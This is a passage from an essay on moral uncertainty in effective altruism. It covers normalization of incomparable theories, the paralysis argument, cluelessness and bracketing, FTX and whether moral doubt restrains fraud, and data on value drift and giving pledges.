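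MacAskill and colleagues start with a mild example of a moral view that doesn't rank every pair of options. On this view, a career as an excellent clarinettist may be neither better nor worse than one as an excellent philosopher, nor exactly as good, although being an outstanding clarinettist is clearly better than being a mediocre philosopher. They suggest assigning numbers to the options in every way that fits the rankings the view does give. One option is more appropriate than another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness under every assignment. This method can compare most pairs of options, though not all.

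This method fails for a more radical view, on which nobody can compare a benefit to one person with a benefit to another. Suppose someone has a credence of 99.99 per cent in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in the radical view. She can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 on utilitarianism, or prevent a different person's headache, worth 1. Since the radical view doesn't rank these options, any numbers fit it, including 1 for the lives and a trillion for the headache. With those numbers, saving the lives scores about 1 million and preventing the headache about 100 million. With other numbers, saving the lives scores higher, so the method implies that neither option is more appropriate, which is absurd.

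MacAskill and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to put a view that rules out comparisons between people on the same scale as utilitarianism. They instead use variance normalization, which gives the two views the same spread of values. Even on the numbers least favourable to saving the lives, the radical view then counts against saving them only about as strongly as utilitarianism counts in favour. Since she has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, she should save the lives whatever numbers she fills in.

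Christian Tarsney objected that some of these theories seem to share a scale. If one theory values only pleasure, and another values both pleasure and beauty but treats them as incomparable, the two surely agree about pleasure. MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced, but suggest that one could give pleasure and beauty the same spread within the second theory, then compare the two theories by the value of pleasure.

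Their reply also works only if credence in the radical view is low. In the headache example, it stops working once her credence in that view reaches about one half. Even then she could act, and would have no reason to let a hundred people die, because saving them is permissible on the radical view and required on utilitarianism. The problem is serious for the averaging formula, but under My Favourite Theory a small credence in nihilism would make no difference, and in a moral parliament the nihilist delegates would have nothing to vote for.

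### Which rule should she use?

Even when every rule gives an answer, the answers can differ widely, as Rethink Priorities found with its simulated parliament. Marcus Davis, its chief executive, concludes in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) that nobody should be very confident that any one cause is best. He thinks even a compelling philosophical argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness is much weaker evidence than a single randomized trial, which effective altruists distrust until further evidence supports it.

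Davis asks readers to imagine ten theories of a biological puzzle, such as the origin of life. Scientists have disagreed for decades, no experiment is likely to settle the matter, and careers depend on defending the theory one started with. He thinks an outsider should not have a credence much above 0.1 in any of the ten, and a biologist in the field should not go much above 0.2, even if many of her colleagues say 0.75. He thinks much of the philosophy used to choose causes is in a similar state. He cites Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which tested several views about the value of future people against a long list of cases. Every view had implausible implications in some cases, so choosing a view meant deciding which implausible implications to accept.

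Each rule has many versions, so a person who has chosen a rule still has decisions to make. Someone who averages has to decide how much credence to give amplified versions of each theory. Someone using approval voting has to decide how good an option must be, on a given theory, to count as approved. Someone using a bargaining rule has to decide whether to treat a theory's representative who insists on getting everything as a tough coalition partner or as a terrorist whom a real parliament would exclude.

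The rules are also not neutral between moral theories. According to contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to a principle allowing it. Davis doubts that T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, would accept a rule that lets many small claims outweigh one person's very strong claim. A contractualist who averages across moral theories may therefore already have given up part of her own.

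She can't wait for a higher rule to choose among the rules, since that would start the regress that Sepielli and Weatherson discuss. But she can often act without choosing a rule. Davis points out that if two charities do the same job, the less efficient one is worse under all the plausible approaches. After she rules out such options, three rules might still recommend three different charities. She would have no proof that one is best, but she could still have good reason to think each is much better than leaving the money in the bank.

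Davis takes the uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but he doesn't defend this at length. It needs a defence because diversifying isn't neutral either, since it fits the moral marketplace better than it fits expected choiceworthiness.

Some readers rejected the idea that we should be morally uncertain. One anti-realist argued in the comments that a person may sensibly form firm convictions on contested questions, such as whether it is good to create happy people. The commenter added that the experts whose disagreement is supposed to make us humble are often confident themselves. They are, but many may be overconfident.

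Another commenter was certain of a form of utilitarianism but felt even less sure than Davis about what to fund. The commenter estimated that GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of tiny soil animals 87,600 times as much as they affect human welfare, and that those animals' lives are almost as likely to be good as bad. So settling every moral question would not be enough to make choosing a charity easy.

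The forum's *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025) then asked whether someone can rationally choose between causes without engaging deeply with philosophy. Several people recommended deferring to experts, but others replied that whom to trust, and how much, is itself a disputed philosophical question. One respondent thought a simple goal, such as fewer children dying, is enough to start with. That goal is enough for choosing between two malaria programmes, but not between preventing malaria and helping hens. The best reply to the worry about paralysis was one respondent's point that if acting rationally required an answer to every objection, hardly anything anyone does would be rational.

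### When to stop inquiring

There is always another argument to read, and one respondent to the poll warned of "perpetual delay". The respondent gave the example of Chidi, a character in the sitcom *The Good Place* whose agonizing over the ethical details of every choice eventually kills him.

A donor who keeps studying before she gives has to weigh what she might learn against the good lost by waiting. Suppose that each year's delay reduces the good her money could do by 4 per cent, and that a change of mind would double that good. If the first year of study has a 10 per cent chance of changing her mind, it raises the expected good of her gift by 10 per cent, so she should wait. A 5 per cent chance in the second year would still just justify waiting, but a 2 per cent chance in the third would not, so she should give at the end of the second year.

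The figures are invented, and she would have to guess her own. But the method can't justify waiting forever, because a donor who never gives gains nothing from what she learns. She may also be able to give part of the money now and study before giving the rest. Waiting makes most sense when nobody suffers much in the meantime. The 10,000 years of moral inquiry that MacAskill described to Wiblin and Harris might do humanity as a whole very little harm, but a child who will catch malaria this year needs help now.

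### The hidden harms of a trip to the supermarket

The Paralysis Argument, by contrast, is a moral argument for inaction. MacAskill and Mogensen direct it at non-consequentialists who think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

The argument starts with the claim that everyday acts can change who is born. A driver on her way to buy milk slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 days in people's lives, even slightly. A single trip may reach that number over time, since each person it delays will have slightly different days afterwards.

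The new people then affect others. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. If the trip eventually leads to the births of a thousand motorists, they will be involved in about ten fatal accidents. It will also prevent the births of other motorists, who would have been involved in about as many.

For a consequentialist, the expected deaths and the expected lives saved cancel out, so the driver may drive to buy milk. But most non-consequentialists think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for helping them or against letting them come to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen add that actively helping someone isn't more important than allowing someone else to help. If a doctor can either save one patient with a vial of medicine or let a colleague save five with it, she should let the colleague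 have it.

Suppose that, whether the driver goes out or stays at home, a hundred people will die and a hundred others will be saved in ways she can't foresee. She causes these deaths and rescues if she goes out, but merely allows them if she stays at home. If causing a death counts twice as much as allowing one, going out scores −200 + 100 = −100 and staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0. The benefit of getting the milk is too small to make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to almost everything else she might do, so she should do as little as possible. Some devout Jains come close to this, since their ideal death is to sit motionless until they starve, harming no living thing.

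MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as absurd, and use it to show that something in ordinary non-consequentialist morality has to change.

The most obvious reply is that effects nobody can foresee don't matter morally. But if "unforeseeable" just means "very improbable", this reply needs a threshold, and it is hard to set one. Someone who may ignore a tiny chance that pressing a button will kill one person should reconsider if it might kill a million. Another reply is that the driver isn't responsible for what other people freely do. But an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator does wrong, even though the dictator gives the orders and could buy the weapons elsewhere. A forum post, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests a narrower idea of causing. On this view, your parents' marriage caused your birth, but your mother's schoolteacher did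 not, even if you would never have existed without her lessons. This fits how people normally assign responsibility, and it separates the driver from the arms dealer, who knows what the weapons are for. Its supporters would still have to say which of an action's effects count as caused by it.

The trip also makes nobody worse off in expectation, which seems relevant. Its remote effects are as likely to save each person alive as to kill them, so nobody has grounds for complaint beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case about an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so everyone is safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to buy it. Some people will disagree, and anyone who thinks the town may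 buy the ambulance because each resident has reason to welcome it can accept the driver's trip to get milk on the same grounds.

Another reply is that the trip may not have harmed its victims overall if they owe their existence to it. But for hundreds or thousands of years, many of the people the new drivers kill would have existed anyway. A further reply is that sitting still can also count as doing harm, for example if an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they aren't completely sure that the argument favours immobility.

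Their preferred solution is to act for the sake of the very long term. Work to prevent human extinction could bring benefits as vast as the hidden harms, so the harms no longer automatically outweigh the benefits. But nearly everything a person does would then have to serve future generations. Non-consequentialists who accepted this solution could no longer complain, as they often do, that consequentialism demands too much.

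Such a view can affect what a person should do even if she isn't certain of it. Suppose the driver is delivering medicine that will save one life, and she has credence *c* in the view that causing a death counts double. If the rest of her credence is in consequentialism and the views share a scale, the expected advantage of going out is 1 − 100*c*, so she should stay at home if *c* is above 1 per cent. If the trip had a million hidden victims instead of a hundred, she should stay at home if *c* were above one in a million.

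This is another case of fanaticism. Someone unsure of her moral view can also escape paralysis by working on the long term. Greaves and Ord's extinction example involved 70 trillion future lives. On the total view, a project that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 70,000 lives in expectation. With a credence of only 0.01 in that view, this would count for 700, which is more than the 100 units of hidden harm in the example. By averaging, she might therefore conclude that she may leave the house only to work on preventing extinction.

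Other rules have less drastic results. Under My Favourite Theory, she would ignore the paralysing view unless it was the one she thought most likely to be true. In Lloyd's version of bargaining, each view's representative owns a share of her time. If the paralysing view's representative owned a tenth, it could keep her at home for at most a tenth of her life, unless it traded with the others for more.

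That the conclusion is absurd is also evidence against the view that leads to it. Someone who believes in duties not to harm should have far more credence in versions that permit a trip to the supermarket than in one that forbids it. Under most rules for handling moral uncertainty, this leaves her free to act. It may not be enough if she averages across moral views, because the hidden harms are so numerous.

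### Clueless about the long run

Consequentialists may let the driver buy her milk, but remote effects cause them a different problem. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea which of our acts will turn out for the best. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves agrees that this is true of our acts' actual results. The effects of helping an old lady across the road don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be about 80 units from zero.

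Greaves thinks people can still act on what they expect. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but not helping her might too, and the two possibilities are equally plausible. These unknown effects therefore cancel out in expectation, which leaves the benefit to the old lady as a reason to help her. This argument assumes that people should give equal credence to possibilities they have no reason to choose between. Lenman rejects that principle because it can produce contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover might give a credence of one half to its being red, since it is either red or not, or a much smaller credence, since there are many other colours. Greaves answers that the principle needs limits, but that ordinary scientific reasoning would be impossible without some version of it.

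She is more worried about cases where there are real arguments on both sides. Bed nets save children, which affects the size of the population. Part of this effect comes from changes in how many children families later have. More people could be a benefit or a burden, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children who survive. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do. Greaves says this kind of doubt leads some people to give less or nothing at all. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails, which would make the problem more widespread.

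Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should have a range of credences instead of an exact one. Suppose that giving money for nets is 10 units better than keeping it at one end of the range, and 5 units worse at the other. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better across the whole range, so the donor may either give or keep the money. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better anywhere in the range, so she may neither give nor keep it. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, thinks that failing to guide action is a weak objection to a moral theory, and prefers to treat cluelessness as a problem about knowledge. That seems right, since a donor who can't tell whether nets do more good than harm in the long run can still buy them, though she loses her justification for saying that they do the most good.

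Moral doubt makes this harder, because she is unsure both whether the population will grow and whether growth would be good. But it can also help if she has some credence in a view on which only people alive now matter, because that view may give her a reason to buy the nets even when the total view leaves her clueless.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people set aside the effects of an action that they are clueless about. In the "bottom-up" version, a person sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on everyone else, as Impartial Partially explains in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026).

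This can go wrong. Suppose an option will either help Leo by 10 and harm Mia by 5, or help Mia by 10 and harm Leo by 5, and nobody has any idea which. It will also harm Sam by 1. Either way, it does 4 units of good in total. But it is unclear whether Leo should expect to gain or lose, and likewise for Mia, so a person following the rule ignores them both and rejects the option because it harms Sam. In the "top-down" version, she looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so she would accept the option.

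Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping those alive in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. They admit that both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, but describe a way to stop people from losing out through a series of exchanges. A commenter on the forum discussion *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that near-term effects may also be too complex to judge, because they include consequences that nobody has thought of.

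*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni 2025) applies the same idea to moral theories. If two options are incomparable on some of a person's theories, she sets those theories aside for that choice and relies on the rest. MacAskill and colleagues' reply to the headache case fails when she gives such theories much of her credence, as Di Giovanni thinks she should. The new rule would work even then, so a donor who mostly believed the total view could still buy the nets because of the view that only present people matter.

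The drawbacks are that a minor theory decides the matter whenever the major ones are set aside, and that her choices can form the same cycle as the preferences for A, B and C. In June 2026, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of Di Giovanni's case for it.

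## Does openness to revision weaken moral commitment?

In 2018 MacAskill urged effective altruists not to become too attached to their present views. Someone who takes this advice may find it hard to keep up a demanding commitment. A donor who gives away a tenth of her income, but thinks that in ten years she may no longer believe in the duty to give, has an excuse to stop in the first year when money is short.

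The idea that openness to revision weakens moral commitment is a guess about psychology, and the opposite guess is also plausible. A donor who was certain of her duty may give up when she first meets a good objection, while a donor who always had a credence of 0.7 in it has already allowed for objections.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams raised a deeper problem in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A utilitarian should therefore tell him to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's opposition as one more preference to add to the sum, when it is one of the convictions on which he has built his life. If George has to drop it whenever the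 sum goes against it, he loses his integrity, because his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

Williams was attacking utilitarianism, but his objection may also apply to a person who averages across moral theories. Suppose George has a credence of 0.3 in the view that he must not work on weapons. His opposition then gets a weight of 0.3 in the calculation, and reading a clever article that lowers his credence to 0.2 could lead him to take the laboratory job. Williams would probably say that a man who can be persuaded so easily was never committed to anything. This objection is closer to Crary's complaint about detached moral thinking than to the charge that acting on moral doubt makes a fetish of rightness.

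But people can also build their lives on terrible convictions. Harman's Max is deeply loyal to the Mafia, and he too could say that weighing his loyalty against other considerations would attack his integrity. So Williams's objection can't exempt anyone's deepest convictions from scrutiny. It is more persuasive as an objection to reconsidering them whenever a new argument or opportunity comes along.

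### Belief and resolve

A resolution, unlike a credence, is a decision about what to do, and it can include a decision about when to reconsider. George could have a credence of only 0.7 that his opposition to weapons is right and still be firmly resolved not to make them. Similarly, a bride can make her vows sincerely while knowing how many marriages end in divorce.

This still allows her and George to listen to arguments. He could review his convictions once a year, with friends who disagree with him, when nobody is offering him a job. He needs to avoid deciding the question again while he has a salary to gain from one answer.

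A promise changes what moral theories recommend. If Alice promises a friend that she will spend her £20 on bed nets, most of the views that allowed her to spend it on dinner now require her to keep her word. She can be as unsure as before about what she owes to strangers but nearly certain about what to do.

### Karnofsky's warning

Critics of effective altruism have worried more about people who reason their way out of ordinary obligations than about people who are too open to revising their moral views. Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, tells of a prominent advocate who, as a graduate student, borrowed a classmate's toaster and let it go mouldy. When she complained, he said he had "run the numbers" and could do more good by working on his thesis. Mounk doesn't know whether the story is true. If it is, the borrower trusted one calculation too much, and he might have returned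 the toaster if he had doubted it.

Karnofsky made a similar point about doubt two months before the collapse of FTX. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022), he warned that maximizing anything means setting everything else aside for it, a terrible idea for anyone unsure of having chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize the good, but he said they could not reliably define or measure it and disagreed profoundly about it. He thought it unclear whether utilitarianism even tells people to be honest and keep their promises. If 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians decided that it does and 20 per cent that it doesn't, he expected the community to be unusually dishonest. The behaviour of the 20 per cent might also change what it made sense for the others to do.

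Karnofsky thought that the movement had mostly avoided this, but he credited its members' good sense and mixture of values rather than its ideas. One reader replied that he had understated the pressures towards moderation, since people want to be liked, to live normal lives and not to embarrass the movement. Karnofsky was more worried after FTX collapsed.

### Would a one in five doubt stop a fraud?

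FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. Much of it was gone because his hedge fund, Alameda Research, had been using it. In *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), Daily Nous, a site that covers academic philosophy, quotes MacAskill's response that the effective altruism community had for years emphasized honesty and "the respect of common-sense moral constraints". It asks how that could be accurate for a movement with utilitarian origins.

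In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) argued that even a pure utilitarian should be extremely sceptical of reasoning that departs wildly from common-sense norms. He added that nobody should be at all confident in utilitarianism, so taking moral uncertainty into account also means respecting common-sense prohibitions. He had earlier written that maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads, very roughly, to concern for consequences combined with "side constraints", or limits on what a person may do for the sake of good results. He admitted that he had treated this point as an afterthought when he presented effective altruism to the public.

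The claim about moral uncertainty can be tested with a simple example. Suppose an entrepreneur has a credence of 0.8 in a theory that favours a fraud whose proceeds would go to charity, and 0.2 in a theory that forbids it. The fraud does B units of good on the first theory and is W units wrong on the second. If the theories share a scale, the expected advantage of committing the fraud is

0.8B − 0.2W

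She should therefore stay honest if W is more than four times B. If the benefit is 10 and the wrong is 100, the expected value of the fraud is 8 − 20 = −12, so she should reject it because of a theory she thinks is probably false, even though it would be right under her favourite theory. A pure utilitarian with the same figures would commit the fraud.

But this protection fails when the sums are large. At $3,200 a life, $1 billion would save about 310,000 people. If the net benefit of the fraud were 300,000 lives, the fraud would have to be worse under the second theory than letting 1.2 million people die for the protection to hold. Few people who believe in a rule against fraud would go that far, and some would allow the fraud at those stakes. A comment on the forum post *Astronomical Cake* makes this objection to MacAskill's appeal to moral uncertainty, on the grounds that every reasonable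 view agrees with utilitarianism when enough is at stake. The problem is worse for someone who gives great weight to the long-term future, as MacAskill does.

An absolute prohibition with infinite weight would stop the fraud, but would also stop Doug from telling a small lie to save ten lives. Other rules for handling moral doubt mostly give less protection. Under My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, the entrepreneur commits the fraud, because 80 per cent of her credence favours it. Variance normalization gives the same result if fraud and honesty are her only options, since it gives each theory equal influence before she applies her credences. In a moral parliament, the 20 delegates who oppose fraud could offer to vote with the 80 who favour it on every other issue in return for honesty. The 80 would refuse if the fraud mattered more to them than anything the 20 could offer.

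The example also assumes that the fraud will succeed. *Astronomical Cake* argues that philosophers have been too quick to assume this about Bankman-Fried. According to the post, Seth Lazar called it "intellectually inconsistent" to believe both that the stakes are astronomical and that integrity is really important, while Kieran Setiya wrote that a more utilitarian view permits a moral defence of Bankman-Fried. *Astronomical Cake* replies that higher stakes make it more important to choose the better option but don't make fraud more likely to be that option. It describes the fraud at FTX as clearly harmful in expectation, even to the causes Bankman-Fried meant to support.

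A utilitarian doesn't need moral uncertainty to reject fraud. Suppose that a successful fraud does 10 units of good, while a fraud that comes to light does 50 units of harm by ruining customers and driving away honest donors. With an 80 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it is wrong even if only results count. *We must be very clear*, a forum post by someone who claims to be about as hardcore a total utilitarian as possible, calls fraud in the service of effective altruism "basically unacceptable".

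This reasoning depends on an honest estimate of the odds. If the entrepreneur thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, and the fraud looks worthwhile again. She has a strong motive to believe the higher figure. Even an accurate calculation might lead her to commit a safer fraud instead of none, as one commenter pointed out in a discussion of FTX. For example, she might take only 40 per cent of her customers' money and put it into stocks and bonds. She would be better protected if she resolved never to commit fraud, before the chance arose, and didn't reconsider because of her own estimate of the odds.

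### Did doubt restrain anyone at FTX?

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off, testified at his trial that he thought only maximizing utility mattered. She said rules against lying and stealing "didn't fit into that framework" (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*).

Ten years before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried wrote that stealing might sometimes be justified in the abstract but basically never is in practice. His reasons were that it breaks a rule society cares about and leads to consequences like jail (quoted by Ryan Carey in the comments on the forum post *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster*, spencerg, 2024). On this view, the rule has no force of its own, and someone who expects to get away with stealing has much less reason to obey it.

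If these statements reflect what he believed, Bankman-Fried had too little moral doubt. But he may not have been a sincere utilitarian. After the collapse he called ethics a "dumb game". The journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* records a dispute over whether the question was about ethics in general or only rules against harming people for good ends. MacAskill, drawing on research into white-collar crime, thinks people who commit fraud often don't see it as fraud. Carey disagrees in this case, because the other defendants said they knew what they were doing was wrong.

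Ellison's story is closer to what critics of openness fear. She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets. In *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023), she says Bankman-Fried's outlook made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time". Her moral views changed gradually under the influence of someone close to her who was also her boss. Openness to revision does not protect against that kind of influence, but a firm rule might have protected her.

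MacAskill's moral uncertainty didn't make him suspicious of Bankman-Fried, though nobody can count the frauds that moral doubt has prevented. In the podcast, MacAskill put his credence in utilitarianism at about 3 per cent, and the commenter Wei Dai asked why Bankman-Fried's confidence in it had not worried him. The figure is lower than it might have been because MacAskill gave much of his credence to the possibilities that no moral view is correct and that the correct view is one nobody has thought of. He was about evenly split between the consequentialist and non-consequentialist views that people hold.

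MacAskill says he was too trusting and there was "a crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. He thinks it would have helped much more to know how badly the company was run, with no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. A working board could have restrained Bankman-Fried whatever his ethical views.

### Who leaves, and why

Effective altruists often discuss loss of commitment, which they call "value drift". The 2018 forum post *Empirical data on value drift* reported what had become of 38 people its author had met in the movement about five years earlier. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a pledge or running a local group. The author sorted them by how large a part effective altruism played in their lives, using donations of about 50 and 10 per cent of income as rough labels.

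| Group | People | At the same level five years later |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 16 | 9 |
| About 10% | 22 | 8 |

More than half had drifted. The post gives the rate for the more dedicated group as about 30 per cent, but its own count of 7 out of 16 is 44 per cent. The sample was small and consisted of people the author had kept in touch with. The post also measured effort rather than belief, so moving donations from one cause to another did not count as drift.

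Many of those who drifted had started a job, moved, married or had children. Most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, which is weak evidence against the idea that people leave because they expect to change their minds. The evidence is weak because the author found most other people in the movement just as confident.

Some people who seem to leave the movement still hold the same values. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle* distinguishes changes in a person's values or motivation from changes in circumstances that make it harder to act on them. One commenter on the 2018 tally said that people in the movement kept assuming that having a baby had made her stop caring about her impact, though nobody assumed this about the father.

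For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members. Most reported no significant drift, and those who reported it often blamed burnout, competing values or a loss of connection to the community. Competing values might include a change of moral view, but burnout and loss of connection have little to do with moral argument.

Another commenter on the tally estimated that about three quarters of the 17 people who founded the Centre for Effective Altruism were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. This is a much better result than the tally's, but founders are unusually committed. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, warns that the estimates come from people with very different levels of engagement, so comparing them directly can mislead.

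Giving What We Can has records for many more people. About 59 per cent of those who take its pledge record a donation in the first year, but only about 30 per cent do so five years on, according to *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025). Members don't have to record their donations, so some of the others may still be giving, but Giving What We Can found no clear sign in its surveys that most of them were. Its latest report, *2025 Impact evaluation*, concludes that people drop out faster than it had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

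These figures show that many people don't keep up a demanding commitment, but not whether moral doubt is the cause. Finding out would require asking new pledgers how sure they are of their moral views, then comparing how long the more and less confident ones keep giving.

### A pledge against one's future self

People take a lifelong pledge partly because they don't trust their future selves. That seems to conflict with openness to revision, since the future self may know more. A pledge is meant to bind a person later on, but under Harry Lloyd's bargaining theory, her old opinions don't bind her.

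The Giving What We Can pledge conflicts less with openness to revision than it may seem to, because it fixes how much a member gives but lets her choose the organizations she thinks will do the most good with the money. She can switch from malaria prevention to hen welfare, or from hen welfare to AI safety, without breaking her pledge. A change of mind about impartiality is harder to reconcile with the pledge, because if she came to believe that she owed far more to her own relatives than to strangers, she would still be committed to acting on a view she had given up.

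The post containing the 2018 tally recommends other ways of binding oneself, some more restrictive than others. Money in a donor-advised fund is already committed to charity, so the donor can't spend it on a fancier wedding, but she can still decide later which charities get it. The post also suggests taking a degree in development economics instead of general economics, because it makes a non-altruistic career harder to enter. But that degree could also make it harder to switch to another cause for good reasons, so someone who expects to learn more about ethics should prefer the fund.

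A pledge is also easier to defend if members can leave it openly. Whitfield has pointed out that members can resign by filling in a form. This makes the pledge less binding than most promises, but a member who uses the form at least has to decide that she no longer accepts the commitment. She could test her reasons more strictly by resolving that, before resigning, she will explain them to a friend who still gives and then wait six months.

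Giving What We Can also offers a trial pledge for people who aren't ready for a lifelong one. Those who take the trial and then the 10 per cent pledge are much more likely to keep it than the average pledger. The trial may strengthen their commitment, or it may only screen out people who would have dropped out anyway. Either way, they had a chance to change their minds before making a lifelong promise.
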